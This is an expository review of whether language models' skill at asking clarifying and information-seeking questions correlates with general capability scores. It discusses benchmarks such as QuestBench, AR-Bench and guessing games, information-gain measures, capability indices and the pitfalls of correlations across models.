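# Question-asking skill and general capability in language models: how far they correlate and what the correlation means

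## What question-asking tests and general capability scores measure

Many requests to language models leave out a fact that the answer depends on. For example, a patient might mention a cough but not a fever, or a customer might ask for a refund without giving an order number. The model can then either guess or ask for the missing fact. Researchers have been building datasets to test question-asking since at least 2019, going by the list in *From Passive to Active Reasoning* (2025).

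Stronger models tend to do better on these tests. In *Shoot First, Ask Questions Later?*, Grand, Pepe and colleagues (2025) had models play a version of Battleship in which one player may ask questions about the hidden ships. Llama-4-Scout, a weaker model, did only slightly better than a player firing at random, while GPT-5 matched or beat the average human. A correlation like this has at least three possible interpretations.

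Asking good questions may be one application of general reasoning. To find a good question, a model has to work out what could still be true, what each possible reply would rule out, and which question would rule out the most. Pedrozo, Soares and de Oliveira (2026), in *Do Reasoning Models Ask Better Questions?*, write that this takes "robust reasoning and planning abilities". If so, the same reasoning ability that helps a model with algebra also helps it ask better questions.

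Asking may instead be a separate skill that improved over the same years. Two abilities that both rise with each generation of models will correlate even if neither contributes to the other. Huang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Know What to Ask and When?*, conclude from their experiments that seeking information over several turns is distinct from producing answers. Li, Kim and Wang (2025) write in *QuestBench* that reasoning ability may be necessary but not sufficient for asking good questions, which is compatible with both views.

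The tests may also reward general ability because of how they are designed. If a model gets a point whenever its final answer is right, it can earn that point with knowledge it had before asking any questions. Huang and colleagues give the example of MediQ, a medical test on which a 30-billion-parameter model got roughly 60–70% of cases right from the incomplete opening information alone. *Safetywashing* (2024), a study of AI safety benchmarks, proposes the rule of thumb that a benchmark highly correlated with general capability probably measures general capability.

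All three could be partly true, or they could be true of different tests. Telling them apart requires looking at what a model does when it asks a question.

### The five steps of asking

Suppose someone asks a model, "How much paint should I buy for my bedroom walls? The tin says a litre covers ten square metres." This problem is underspecified, meaning that the information given is not enough to determine the answer.

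The model first has to notice that the message is missing something. The message looks complete because it contains a number and a unit, and "about five litres" would look like an answer.

Then it has to choose what to ask. The amount of paint depends on the area of the walls and the number of coats, not on the colour.

The asker then has to word the question. "How big is the room?" is about the right thing, but many people would answer with the floor area, twelve square metres, which is close to useless here. "How long and wide is the room, and how high are the walls?" gets the answer four metres by three, and two and a half metres high.

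Now the model must decide whether to stop asking questions. The user still hasn't said how many coats they want. Two is usual, so the model could assume two and mention the assumption, or it could ask, which would take a few seconds of the user's time. Suppose it asks, and the user wants two. Allowing for a door and a window would reduce the amount needed by perhaps another half a litre, which most people would ignore.

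Last, the model has to use the replies. The walls are 14 metres long in total and 2.5 metres high, so their area is 35 square metres. Two coats have to cover 70 square metres, which takes seven litres. A model that did everything right up to this point could still double the floor area instead of the wall area and recommend 2.4 litres.

Psychologists divide human question-asking in much the same way. *Question-asking in childhood* (Ronfard, Zambrana and colleagues, 2018), a review, lists four components: initiation, formulation, expression, and response evaluation with follow-up. Formulation covers both choosing what to ask and phrasing it. Expression is deciding whether to ask someone the question. It deserves attention in models too, because models don't reliably ask about the gaps they notice. *Knowing but Not Showing* (2026) reports that models recognize ambiguity but rarely ask about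 it.

Ronfard and colleagues also warn that the components need not occur in order and that they affect one another. A child with a friendly adult nearby may put little effort into making a question precise because they can ask again, while someone who gets only one question for an expert may prepare it carefully. Models could well differ in the same way depending on whether they are allowed one question or twenty.

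Work on language models often uses a coarser division. *Clarify When Necessary* (Zhang and Choi, 2023) splits clarification into deciding when to clarify, deciding what to ask, and responding with the new information. That suits a single exchange, but in longer conversations the model also has to know when to stop asking. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) counts this among the hard parts that remain after a model has decided to clarify.

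### The main test formats

No common format tests all five steps equally, and some test only one.

In the simplest format, the model picks a question from a list. In one example from *QuestBench*, Janet had some eggs and ate one, and the problem is to work out how many she has now. The model can choose to ask how many eggs she had at the start, ask how many she ate, or say that no question is necessary. The correct choice is to ask how many she had at the start. The main advantage of this format is that Li and colleagues can mark the choice against a known correct answer, without human judgement. But it doesn't test whether the model can word a question itself, ask a second one, or use the reply.

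Huang and colleagues extend this design to several turns. In most of their problems, up to four facts are missing, and the model requests one at a time, receives its value, and decides whether to request another. The test therefore also covers deciding when to stop and using the replies. They score these two skills separately with a measure called final sufficiency, which is whether the facts a model obtained determine the answer, regardless of the answer it gives.

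In guessing games, the model words its own questions. It knows there is a hidden target, such as an animal or a city, and asks yes/no questions until it can name the target. The answerer may be a program, another model or a person. *GuessingGame* (2025) allows questions of any form. In Grand and colleagues' Battleship game, the player also chooses on every turn whether to ask a question or fire a shot, so deciding when to stop asking matters too. These games barely test whether a model notices that it lacks information, because it learns this from the rules at the start.

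Ask-or-answer tests are at the opposite extreme. *What Is a Clarification?* (2026) includes a baseline in which the model reads a user's question and returns one of three words: ANSWER, CLARIFY or ABSTAIN. The prompt forbids it to write the clarifying question. Researchers can summarize such results as a clarification rate, the share of cases in which a model asks instead of answering. In richer versions, the conversation continues. *ClarifyMT-Bench* (2025) has 6,120 multi-turn interactions with six types of simulated user, some of them unhelpful. The ten models tested tended to ask too little.

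Many ask-or-answer tests concern ambiguity, which Li and colleagues distinguish from underspecification. An ambiguous request has several readings, each with an answer, so a model can respond by answering all of them. That approach doesn't work for the egg problem, which is underspecified and has only one reading, with no answer.

So a model could do very well at picking the right question about Janet's eggs and badly at choosing between ANSWER and CLARIFY, or the reverse. The two tests have very little in common, yet both results would count as evidence about "question-asking". What a reported correlation between question-asking and general capability means therefore depends a good deal on which of the five steps went into the score.

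### Measuring a question in bits

Guessing games have one large advantage over the paint conversation, because researchers can list every possible target and measure how much each question narrows the list.

Information gain is the entropy before a question minus the entropy after the reply. Entropy measures uncertainty. For N equally likely possibilities, it is log₂ N bits, the number of times one would have to halve the list to reach a single item. In general, it is −Σ p log₂ p, where p is the probability of each possibility.

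Pedrozo and colleagues use the 40 most populous cities in the world as targets, so the initial uncertainty is log₂ 40 = 5.32 bits. If the answer to the model's first question is yes for exactly 20 of the cities, either reply leaves 20 candidates. The uncertainty then falls to log₂ 20 = 4.32 bits, an information gain of exactly 1 bit.

Now suppose that the question is true of only 10. A "yes" leaves 10 cities and gains 2 bits. A "no" leaves 30 and gains only 0.42. The "no" is three times as likely, so the average is

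¼ × 2 + ¾ × 0.415 ≈ 0.81 bits.

That average is the expected information gain, which one can compute before hearing the reply. Its maximum for a yes/no question is 1 bit, reached only when "yes" and "no" are equally likely. When all the candidates are equally likely, the best question splits them into two groups of the same size (Mazzaccara, Testoni and Bernardi, 2024, *Learning to Ask Informative Questions*). A question that names a single city, such as "Is it Lagos?", has a much lower expected gain of about 0.17 bits.

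If the city is Lagos, though, the realized gain is the full 5.32 bits, so a lucky guess can look like a good question in the record of one game. Pedrozo and colleagues score the realized gain, but they use each of the 40 cities as the target three times, so a model that always guesses Lagos first gets the full gain from that guess in 3 games out of 120.

Their design also shows why the gain per question is more useful than the total. Any model that narrows the list to the right city gains 5.32 bits in total, however many questions it asks. A model that needs six questions averages 0.89 bits per question, while one that needs twelve averages 0.44.

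These measures rest on several assumptions, including that replies are correct. Grand and colleagues allow for mistakes by subtracting the uncertainty that an unreliable answerer adds. By their formula, if the answerer is wrong one time in ten, even a perfect half-and-half question has an expected gain of only 0.53 bits. Mazzaccara and colleagues assume that all candidates are equally likely and that the model keeps track of everything earlier replies have ruled out. A question that looks wasteful on the researchers' list might be sensible given the probabilities the model assigns to the candidates, or the model may have lost track of earlier replies.

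### One number for general ability

The other variable in the correlation is a general capability score, a single number for a model's overall ability. Researchers calculate it from the model's results on many ordinary benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks with a rule for scoring them. The research group Epoch AI publishes one such score, the Epoch Capabilities Index, and compares it to an IQ test because it is meant to measure a broad ability useful across many tasks. Epoch AI's *Overview* says the index uses 41 benchmarks.

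A plain average would not work, because different models have taken different benchmarks and some benchmarks are much harder than others. Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows a technique from educational testing, item response theory, which can compare students who sat different exams. It gives each model a capability C, and each benchmark a difficulty D and a slope α, and looks for the values that best fit all the known results under the formula

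expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D))).

When capability equals difficulty, the expected score is 50%. The slope determines how quickly the score changes around that point. The benchmarks ARC-AGI and WeirdML both have a difficulty of 145.4, but as a model's capability goes from 140 to 150, its expected score rises from 25% to 72% on ARC-AGI and only from 39% to 59% on WeirdML. The units are arbitrary, and Epoch AI fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) gives the technical background.

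Other capability scores are calculated differently. The Intelligence Index on Artificial Analysis' *AI Model Evaluations* page combines nine evaluations, and *Safetywashing* uses the first principal component of a set of benchmarks, roughly the single direction in which models differ most. All of these scores depend on the tests they include. *When and What to Ask* (2026) criticizes benchmarks for typically presenting a fully specified query and judging only the final answer. A model that was excellent at asking questions but mediocre at everything else would probably get a mediocre score, and Epoch AI warns that highly specialized models can score low despite being very capable in their own domain.

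### What a correlation compares

A correlation coefficient runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means no relationship of the kind it measures. Pearson's coefficient measures how closely the points on a graph fit a straight line. Spearman's replaces each score with its rank and measures how well the two rankings agree.

Suppose five models have capability scores of 110, 120, 130, 140 and 150, and score 10%, 85%, 93%, 95% and 96% on a question-asking test. Both measures put the models in the same order, so Spearman's rank correlation is 1. Pearson's correlation is only 0.78, because the test scores rise sharply and then level off. Benchmark scores often level off as models approach full marks, which is why Epoch AI prefers rank correlations. But rank correlations can be sensitive to small differences in scores. If the two best models swapped test scores, which differ by one percentage point, Spearman's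 coefficient would drop to 0.9, while Pearson's would barely change.

In a correlation across models, each data point is one model, and the coefficient shows whether models with higher general scores also ask better questions. Ordinary benchmarks already correlate strongly with each other. Epoch AI found a median Spearman correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 when the two came from different categories, such as mathematics and coding. A question-asking test that correlated at 0.7 with a general score would look much like any other benchmark. Partial correlation, the correlation between two scores after removing what each shares with a third, is one way to look for a relationship beyond this usual agreement.

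It isn't always clear what counts as one model. Pedrozo and colleagues run Qwen3-8B with and without chain-of-thought reasoning, in which a model writes out intermediate steps before it replies. They also compare a version of Llama-3.1-8B with one post-trained on language games. Post-training is any further training after a model's initial training on large amounts of text. These could count as four points on the graph or as two.

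A correlation across problems treats each problem as a data point and may involve only one model. On the logic problems in *QuestBench*, Li and colleagues found a correlation of −0.41 between whether o1-preview picked the right question and the expected number of random guesses needed to find it, so the model did worse where right questions were scarcer. This result is about what makes a problem hard, which researchers could not have learned from a ranking of models.

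Li and colleagues also combine the two approaches. Each data point is one model on one problem, and they correlate how well the model solves the complete version with how well it identifies the missing fact. The Spearman correlations range from 0.22 to 0.40, depending on the type of problem.

Such pooled figures are hard to interpret, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a weak model solves 30 of 100 problems and asks the right question on 30, while a strong model solves 70 and asks the right question on 70. Suppose also that asking and solving are unrelated within each model, so the strong model asks the right question on 70% of the problems it can solve and 70% of those it can't, and the weak model does so on 30% of each. The correlation across problems is then zero for each model, but pooling all 200 model-problem pairs gives a correlation of 0.16, entirely because the strong model is better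 at both.

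## Do stronger models ask more informative questions?

Stronger models usually ask more informative questions, but their advantage ranges from large to almost nothing, depending on the task and the models compared. Several of the studies below tested models from 2024, which are far behind the best of late 2026, so their results are more useful for seeing what changes with size than for judging what models can do today.

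An early comparison suggested that a model's size might not matter much to the quality of its questions, but it didn't measure how informative they were. Javaji and Zhu (2024), in *What Would You Ask When You First Saw a²+b²=c²?*, gave eight models nearly 2,000 statements, mostly from physics, chemistry and mathematics, and asked for the five questions someone would ask on first seeing each one. GPT-4 and Mistral 8x7B took most of the top scores, but Phi-2, which has only 2.7 billion parameters (the numbers a model learns in training), often did as well or better. The 70-billion-parameter version of Llama 2 did worse. Nobody answered the questions. Language models graded them for relevance, coherence and diversity, and a set of questions can score well on all three without helping the asker learn anything.

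### Larger models in the same family

*From Passive to Active Reasoning* introduced AR-Bench, a benchmark that checks whether a model's questions help it make progress. The paper tested eight models, all from 2024 or early 2025, on three games with 25 rounds each.

In the detective cases, the model questions five suspects, only one of whom had a motive, an opportunity and access to the murder weapon. In the situation puzzles, it reads a strange story, such as one about a family that gets a letter from a man buried months earlier, and asks yes/no questions until it can explain what happened. In number guessing, it has to find a four-digit number with no repeated digits. After each guess, it learns how many digits are in the right place and how many are in the number but in the wrong place.

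AR-Bench scores the final answer, and it also gives a process score for how far the questions have got. Each story comes with a list of key questions, such as whether the man faked his death. The process score is the share of these that the conversation so far is enough to answer, according to Llama-3.1-405B. In number guessing, the score measures how close the latest guess is to the secret. A digit in the right place earns a quarter of the marks, and a correct digit in the wrong place earns an eighth. These were the scores of five models after the last round:

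| Model | Detective cases | Situation puzzles | Number guessing | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 43.0% | 28.6% | 28.6% | 33.4% |
| Llama-3.1-70B | 43.0% | 32.2% | 44.8% | 40.0% |
| Llama-3.1-405B | 45.5% | 39.4% | 59.5% | 48.1% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 44.0% | 40.8% | 43.6% | 42.8% |
| GPT-4o | 51.2% | 44.0% | 70.1% | 55.1% |

The paper reports that Llama-3.1-405B improves on the 8B model by an average of 31.8% and on the 70B model by 16.7%, and that GPT-4o is another 20.3% ahead. The averages in its table give 44%, 20% and 14%, but the models rank in the same order.

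Most of the improvement comes from number guessing, where going from 8 billion to 405 billion parameters raised the score by 31 points, compared with 11 in the situation puzzles and 2.5 in the detective cases. Number guessing is also the game where the process score least reflects the information gained. If the secret is 1958, an opening guess of 0234 scores zero, yet it rules out all but 360 of the 5,040 possible numbers, a gain of 3.8 bits. A model that guesses 1957 twice scores 75% both times, even though the second guess provides no new information.

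The score after the last round is still a reasonable sign of how well a model has played, because a model can hardly get near the secret without learning from earlier guesses. The 8B model scored 28.6% after 25 rounds, barely above the 25% that a random guess scores on average. Llama-4-Scout was in a similar position in Battleship. So part of the correlation here comes from including a model that can't play the game.

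GPT-4o may have had an advantage in the detective cases and situation puzzles because it wrote them, including the key questions. But its biggest lead over Llama-3.1-405B was in number guessing, where this can't have mattered.

Progress slowed as the games went on. The average process score rose by 7.7% between rounds 5 and 10, but by only 2.5% between rounds 20 and 25. Given 100 rounds, Llama-3.1-70B reached an average of 54% across the three games, about the same as GPT-4o reached in 25, so GPT-4o's advantage over Llama was mostly that it needed fewer rounds.

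Undergraduates did better than GPT-4o. They solved 80% of the detective cases, compared with 54% for GPT-4o, and 100% of the number games, compared with 35%. Their lead on the situation puzzles was small, at 67 to 63. The human sample was small and GPT-4o dates from May 2024, so these results aren't evidence that people still ask better questions than the best models.

### Different models reading the same conversation

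The final scores don't follow the process scores closely. GPT-4o-mini named the right murderer in 62% of cases and GPT-4o in 54%, although GPT-4o's questions had uncovered more. To separate asking from answering, the researchers recorded conversations by Llama-3.1-70B and Llama-3.1-405B and had five models give a final answer from the same transcripts.

In number guessing, accuracy depended little on which model read the transcript. All five models got 7% or 8% right from the 70B model's guesses, and between 10% and 13% from the 405B model's. GPT-4o got 13% right from the 405B model's guesses but 35% when it made its own, so almost all of its advantage came from making more useful guesses.

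The situation puzzles showed the opposite pattern. When models wrote explanations from the same 405B conversations, scores ranged from 29% for Llama-3.1-8B to 50% for Llama-3.1-405B. Replacing the 70B conversations with the 405B ones helped two of the five models slightly and hurt the other three, even though the 405B conversations covered more of the key questions. The final score is a crude character-level comparison with the official explanation, and it seems to depend much more on which model writes the explanation than on what the questions uncovered. We would therefore learn very little about question-asking skill by correlating this score with general capability.

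### The same model with reasoning on and off

One model can be stronger than another in ways other than size. In a city-guessing game published in January 2026, Pedrozo and colleagues also varied whether the model reasoned before asking. The models, all from 2024 or 2025, each played 120 games of up to 30 turns. In one version the model could see which of the 40 cities were still possible, and in the other it saw only the conversation so far. Bits per turn are the average information gain.

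| Model | Reasoning | Wins, cities shown | Bits per turn, cities shown | Wins, cities hidden | Bits per turn, cities hidden |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | No | 100% | 0.64 | 81% | 0.35 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, post-trained on language games | No | 100% | 0.63 | 78% | 0.40 |
| Qwen3-8B | No | 77% | 0.42 | 8% | 0.17 |
| Qwen3-8B | Yes | 100% | 0.65 | 94% | 0.41 |
| Qwen3-30B Instruct | No | 100% | 0.70 | 10% | 0.14 |
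| Qwen3-30B Thinking | Yes | 100% | 0.78 | 93% | 0.42 |

With the cities shown, the results are roughly as expected. The larger Qwen model with reasoning did best, averaging 7.1 turns. That is close to the minimum, since halving a list of 40 takes five or six questions and the player then has to name the city.

With the cities hidden, Qwen3-30B without reasoning won 10% of its games, while Llama-3.1-8B, an older and smaller model also without reasoning, won 81%. Qwen3-8B won 8% with reasoning off and 94% with it on, using the same weights both times. The two Qwen3-30B entries are separately released models.

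How well Qwen3-8B plays this game therefore depends on whether reasoning is on, and its general capability score would too. A researcher who took the capability score from runs with reasoning and the win rate from runs without it would find a fairly strong model at the bottom of the graph. If the settings match, turning reasoning on will probably raise both scores, so including runs from both settings would strengthen the correlation. That fits the idea that asking questions draws on general reasoning. But Llama-3.1-8B did well without writing out any reasoning, so a lack of size doesn't explain Qwen3-30B Instruct's poor performance.

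The average bits per turn also depends on how long the games last. Finding one city among 40 takes 5.32 bits, so a model that plays all 30 turns can't average more than 0.18 bits per turn, however good its questions are. Qwen3-8B without reasoning averaged 0.17. By the end of its games it had gained 4.95 bits on average, which leaves less uncertainty than a choice between two cities, yet it won only 8% of the time. One likely reason is that the instructions don't tell the player about the list of 40. A "yes" to "Is it in Nigeria?" leaves only Lagos on the researchers' list, but the player still has to choose among all the cities in Nigeria.

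So Qwen3-8B's low figure comes mostly from failing to finish, and reasoning may have helped it more with finishing than with asking. Qwen3-30B Instruct, however, did ask less useful questions. It gained only 3.81 bits in total, which left about three possible cities.

Reasoning doesn't help with every task. *Bayesian Elicitation with LLMs* (Hobor, Brcic and colleagues, 2026) tested how well eleven models could estimate statistics such as the share of Americans who have smoked at least 100 cigarettes. The models didn't need to ask any questions. Larger models were much more accurate, with a median error of about 23% for Claude Opus 4.5 against about 90% for the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5, but more reasoning effort made no consistent difference. Reasoning can't supply a health statistic that a model never learned, though it can help the model keep track of which cities are left.

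### Thinking of a good question and choosing one

If stronger models do ask better questions, they might be better at thinking of them or at choosing between them. Pedrozo and colleagues examined this by using Gemini 2.5 Flash to extract every candidate question from the two Qwen models' reasoning. With the cities hidden, the 8B model considered more candidates per turn than the 30B model (9.7 against 7.6) but picked its best one less often (19% against 25%). With the cities shown, the 8B model picked its best candidate more often, but the 30B model's best candidates were better, averaging 1.40 bits against 1.11.

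These figures are hard to interpret because the researchers scored each candidate question by how much information it would have yielded given the actual target. The "best question" is therefore often a lucky guess at the city, and a model loses credit for sensibly asking something else.

*Re-Search* (November 2026) has a cleaner design. Four models, including GPT-5.4, played a questioning game based on 200 papers. In each round, all four proposed a question and one of them chose which to ask. After 30 rounds, the final scores were between 5.19 and 5.34 whichever model chose. The weaker models scored over a point more than they had with only their own questions. They also favoured their own proposals, so they weren't simply copying GPT-5.4's choices. The models therefore differed mainly in the questions they thought of.

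In the paint example, this would mean that a weak model can rank wall height above colour in importance when given both, but may not suggest wall height unprompted. If this holds for other tasks, tests such as QuestBench, where the model picks from a list, leave out the step on which strong and weak models differ most.

Results from a related task give some support to the idea that stronger models ask more informative questions. *Improving Information Extraction with Learned Queries* (2026) had five models write questions for extracting facts from documents, most of them medical. Several other models then used the questions, and the researchers averaged the results, so the differences come from the questions and not from the models that read the documents. On a scale of 0 to 100, Qwen3-4B scored 54.8 and Qwen3-8B 53.4, while GPT-OSS-120B scored 74.9, GPT-5.2 76.1 and Gemini-3.1-Pro 72.1.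 The large models scored much higher than the small ones, but scores differed little within each group. GPT-5.2 scored only 1.2 points higher than GPT-OSS-120B, though it costs over 40 times as much per token. The models were questioning documents rather than people, however, and didn't have to react to replies or decide when to stop.

### Clarifying questions and exam questions

*ClarifyMT-Bench*, from December 2025, graded the clarifying questions that ten models asked about ordinary requests such as "Help me write a report," which don't come with rules telling the model to ask. GPT-4.1 scored each question from 0 to 5 on how well it would resolve the ambiguity. Stronger models generally scored higher, but DeepSeek-V3 was near the bottom with Llama-3.1-8B, despite having more than 80 times as many parameters. Gemini-2.5-Flash, a model built for speed and low cost, had the highest average,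 ahead of o3 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Human raters also put Gemini-2.5-Flash first and gave low scores to DeepSeek-V3 and Llama-3.1-8B.

Size helped more consistently with deciding whether to ask or answer. Averaged over the six types of simulated user, Llama-3.1-70B made the right choice 77% of the time and the 8B version 71%. Qwen-2.5-72B did so 75% of the time and the 7B version 58%. Reasoning models had no advantage. The reasoning model o3 scored 64%, compared with 72% for GPT-4.1, and DeepSeek-R1 scored 69%, compared with 72% for DeepSeek-V3.

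Which of the two Qwen models did better also depended on the turn. On the first turn, the 7B model was right 87% of the time and the 72B model 79%. By the third turn, they had fallen to 21% and 37%. The 7B model seems to have roughly followed a fixed pattern of asking one question and then answering, whatever the user said. Because the opening requests in this benchmark are all ambiguous, that pattern would do very well at first and badly later.

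A stronger model may also request fewer of the facts it needs and still solve more problems. Huang and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-30B, both with reasoning, on problems with known missing facts. When one fact was missing, the 4B model requested it 92% of the time and the 30B model 78%, but the 30B model got more final answers right (56% against 50%). With four facts missing, the 4B model again covered more of them (68% against 60%) but got fewer answers right (34% against 40%). Which model is better at asking depends on whether one counts the facts obtained or the problems solved.

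Writing exam questions is a different skill from asking informative questions. In *Benchmarking at the Edge of Comprehension*, Marro, Yu and colleagues (2026) had eight models write mathematics questions for each other, one in each of 44 topics. They estimated one score for how well each model answers questions and another for how well it sets questions that other models fail. The rank correlation between the two scores was 0.69. Llama 4 Maverick ranked notably higher at answering questions than at setting them, while GPT-4o ranked notably higher at setting them.

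That doesn't directly show whether asking goes with general ability, because an examiner already knows the answer. The examiner wants a question that the other side will find hard, while someone who lacks a fact wants one that is easy to answer. "How high are the walls?" would be a terrible exam question, but an assistant helping someone buy paint needs to ask it.

Part of the correlation also comes from the study's design. A question counts only if the model that wrote it can answer it correctly, and all 44 from GPT-5.2 passed this check, while only 8 from GPT-3.5 did. The question-setting score also depends on how well a model spots mistakes in other models' answers, and Marro and colleagues warn against treating it as a measure of capability outside their test. With only eight models, a correlation of 0.69 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about zero to above 0.9.

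### Frontier models in September 2026

The more recent *Playing log(N)-Questions over Wikipedia Abstracts* (Potash, 2026) compared six leading models of autumn 2026. Each model received between 4 and 1,024 opening paragraphs from Wikipedia and asked yes/no questions to find the one secretly chosen as the target. It got just enough questions to succeed if every question halved the remaining candidates, so ten for 1,024 paragraphs. A second copy of the same model, which saw only the target, answered the questions.

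Claude Opus 5 came last, winning 28 of 68 games. The other five models, Kimi K3, Grok 4.6, GLM-5.3, Gemini 3.8 Flash and GPT-5.6 Sol, each won between 45 and 56. Potash notes that this reverses the order on general leaderboards, where Opus 5 is at or near the top. From the win rates alone, one might conclude that the strongest model asks the worst questions.

In 82% of the games that Opus 5 lost, the copy answering the questions caused the loss by giving a wrong answer. In nearly all of the clear cases, it said "No" to something stated in the paragraph's first sentence. Opus 5's questions could therefore have caused about seven of its 40 losses. For the other five models, most losses (about 63%) came from questions that failed to separate the target from another paragraph.

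Potash also estimated the information in each question from the balance of "yes" and "no" replies, and found that it correlated with win rate at 0.88 across the six models. Wrong replies may have inflated this figure, because a model that often says "No" by mistake loses more games and its questions look more lopsided than they are. On the opening question, the share of "yes" replies ranged from 49% for some models to 22% for another. Questions that get a "yes" 22% of the time can yield at most 0.76 bits on average.

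Only two models gained a full bit per question, and they were the only two that asked about titles. Asking whether the title begins with a letter from A to M, for example, can split the list almost exactly in half, whatever the paragraphs are about. A high score in bits can therefore come from noticing a feature of the game, and the same model may not do well on tasks without such a shortcut, such as diagnosing a patient.

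The game also magnifies small differences. The results of the five leading models fit a success rate of 92.8% per question, which gives an 86% chance of winning with two questions but only 47% with ten. Even so, Potash could barely distinguish those five models.

The amount of reasoning varied by a factor of 4.5 between models but had little relation to their success, and the correlation between cost and performance was −0.05. All six models did at least some reasoning before they asked, whereas the big jump in the city game was between reasoning and not reasoning at all.

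## Finding the missing fact compared with solving the complete problem

QuestBench allows a closer comparison than a guessing game does, because each of its incomplete problems also exists in complete form. The model has to pick the question that would supply the missing fact in the incomplete version, but only has to solve the problem in the complete one. If picking the question takes only the reasoning used to solve problems, a model that can solve the complete version should usually find the right question.

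### How the problems work

Li and colleagues describe each problem as a set of variables, their possible values, the constraints relating them, the values already known, and a target to work out. In the problem about Janet's eggs, x₀ is the number of eggs she had at the start, x₁ is the number she ate, and the target y is the number she has now. The constraint is y = x₀ − x₁, and the only known value is x₁ = 1. Knowing x₀ would be enough to calculate y, so x₀ is a "sufficient" variable.

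Every underspecified problem in QuestBench needs only one more value, though sometimes the value of any one of several variables is enough. A problem that needs three facts becomes this kind of problem after two good questions, so accuracy on QuestBench should be an upper limit on accuracy when more facts are missing.

One measure of difficulty is the average number of random guesses needed to pick a correct option. If s of the n options are correct and the guesser never repeats a guess, that average is (n + 1) / (s + 1). The egg problem has three options and one correct answer, so it takes two guesses on average.

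There are four sets of problems. The logic set has rules about an imaginary person called Alice, on average 48 rules covering 38 attributes. In a small made-up example, Alice is stubborn if she is jittery and strange, and she is strange if she is stubborn and smart. We know that she is jittery and smart, and the problem is to work out whether she is stubborn. The right question to ask is whether she is strange. If she is, the first rule makes her stubborn, and if she isn't, she can't be stubborn, because the second rule would then make her strange. A good question has to let the model solve the problem whatever the reply is. In this set the model names an attribute itself instead of choosing from a numbered list.

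The planning set uses toy blocks. Each problem gives the model part of the starting arrangement, and the model must find the shortest series of moves to a goal, such as putting block b on block a. If block d might be sitting on b, the model should ask whether it is, because it would then have to move d first. Some problems need no further information, so the correct choice is "No questions needed".

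The other two sets contain the same kind of school arithmetic, one as equations and the other as word problems. Li and colleagues built them from problems that already included an irrelevant number. One example has 10 eggs and 5 ribbons in a basket and asks only about the eggs. They removed the irrelevant number along with the necessary one, so a model can't just ask about any unknown number. These problems are small, with three or four variables on average.

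### Scores in 2024 and early 2025

Li and colleagues ran their tests between June 2024 and March 2025, so all the models are now old. These are the shares of problems on which each model made the right choice, without worked examples or an instruction to reason step by step:

| Model | Logic | Planning | Equations | Word problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| o1-preview | 49.9% | 42.3% | 98.0% | 91.3% |
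| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 37.4% | 47.3% | 96.7% | 84.7% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 30.1% | 7.5% | 94.7% | 91.3% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 29.4% | 7.6% | 73.5% | 71.2% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 29.1% | 19.8% | 48.3% | 77.8% |
| GPT-4o | 27.4% | 24.5% | 96.7% | 86.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 26.0% | 14.4% | 75.5% | 41.0% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 16.8% | 8.5% | 96.7% | 71.9% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.1% | 10.8% | 32.5% | 49.7% |

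The best models already scored close to full marks on arithmetic, so those scores are of little use for distinguishing strong models from very strong ones.

On logic, the two reasoning models scored highest, and the next five models were within about four points of each other. Gemma 2 27B, a fairly small open model, scored two points higher than GPT-4o. With 1,150 problems, a gap that size could easily be chance, so it is sensible to treat the two as level. Even a tie is surprising, because GPT-4o was much stronger on most other benchmarks.

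Some of the scores depend heavily on the prompt. Gemma 2 2B got almost nothing right on logic, but with four worked examples it scored 25.1%, about the same as GPT-4o with the same help (25.6%). It is very unlikely to have learned to reason from four examples, so its first score probably reflects how it responded to the instructions more than its reasoning ability. Chain-of-thought prompting raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's planning score from 7.5% to 34.0% but lowered its equations score from 94.7% to 74.2%.

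A simple search program does far better than any of these models, scoring 99.8% on logic and 93.9% on planning when it searches ten steps deep. With only three steps, it scores 39.0% on logic, which only o1-preview beat. The models don't seem to have searched in this way on the planning problems. On those problems, o1-preview's accuracy had almost no correlation with the depth of search required (0.01), but a fairly strong negative correlation with the expected number of random guesses (−0.54). Li and colleagues suggest that some models may have been guessing, or checking the options one at a time.

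### Keeping only the problems a model can solve

To compare asking with solving, Li and colleagues put a missing fact back into each problem. Where several different facts would have done, this produced several complete versions. They then recalculated each model's asking score using only the problems for which it had solved at least one complete version. The results without chain of thought were:

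| Model | Logic problems kept (of 1,150) | Logic score, before and after | Planning problems kept (of 7,500) | Planning score, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 1,150 | 37.4% → 37.4% | 4,273 | 47.3% → 53.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 1,120 | 30.1% → 30.8% | 4,368 | 7.5% → 11.3% |
| GPT-4o | 1,150 | 27.4% → 27.4% | 2,275 | 24.5% → 33.4% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 1,127 | 29.1% → 29.6% | 2,175 | 19.8% → 28.7% |
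| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 1,127 | 16.8% → 17.1% | 1,288 | 8.5% → 16.1% |
| Gemma 2 27B | 1,111 | 29.4% → 29.8% | 117 | 7.6% → 30.8% |
| Gemma 2 9B | 1,116 | 26.0% → 26.2% | 95 | 14.4% → 21.1% |
| Gemma 2 2B | 1,101 | 0.1% → 0.1% | 1 | 10.8% → 0.0% |

Planning scores generally rose, while logic scores hardly changed. The pattern was the same with chain of thought, and GPT-4o's planning score rose from 16.4% to 35.7%. Most models' arithmetic scores changed little, although a few changed by ten points or more where only a few dozen problems remained.

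The logic scores couldn't have changed much, because almost no problems were dropped. Removing 39 problems could have raised Gemma 2 27B's score to 30.4% at most, and GPT-4o's two scores cover exactly the same problems. The logic result therefore does little to support Li and colleagues' interpretation that models can reason well and still fail to see what is missing.

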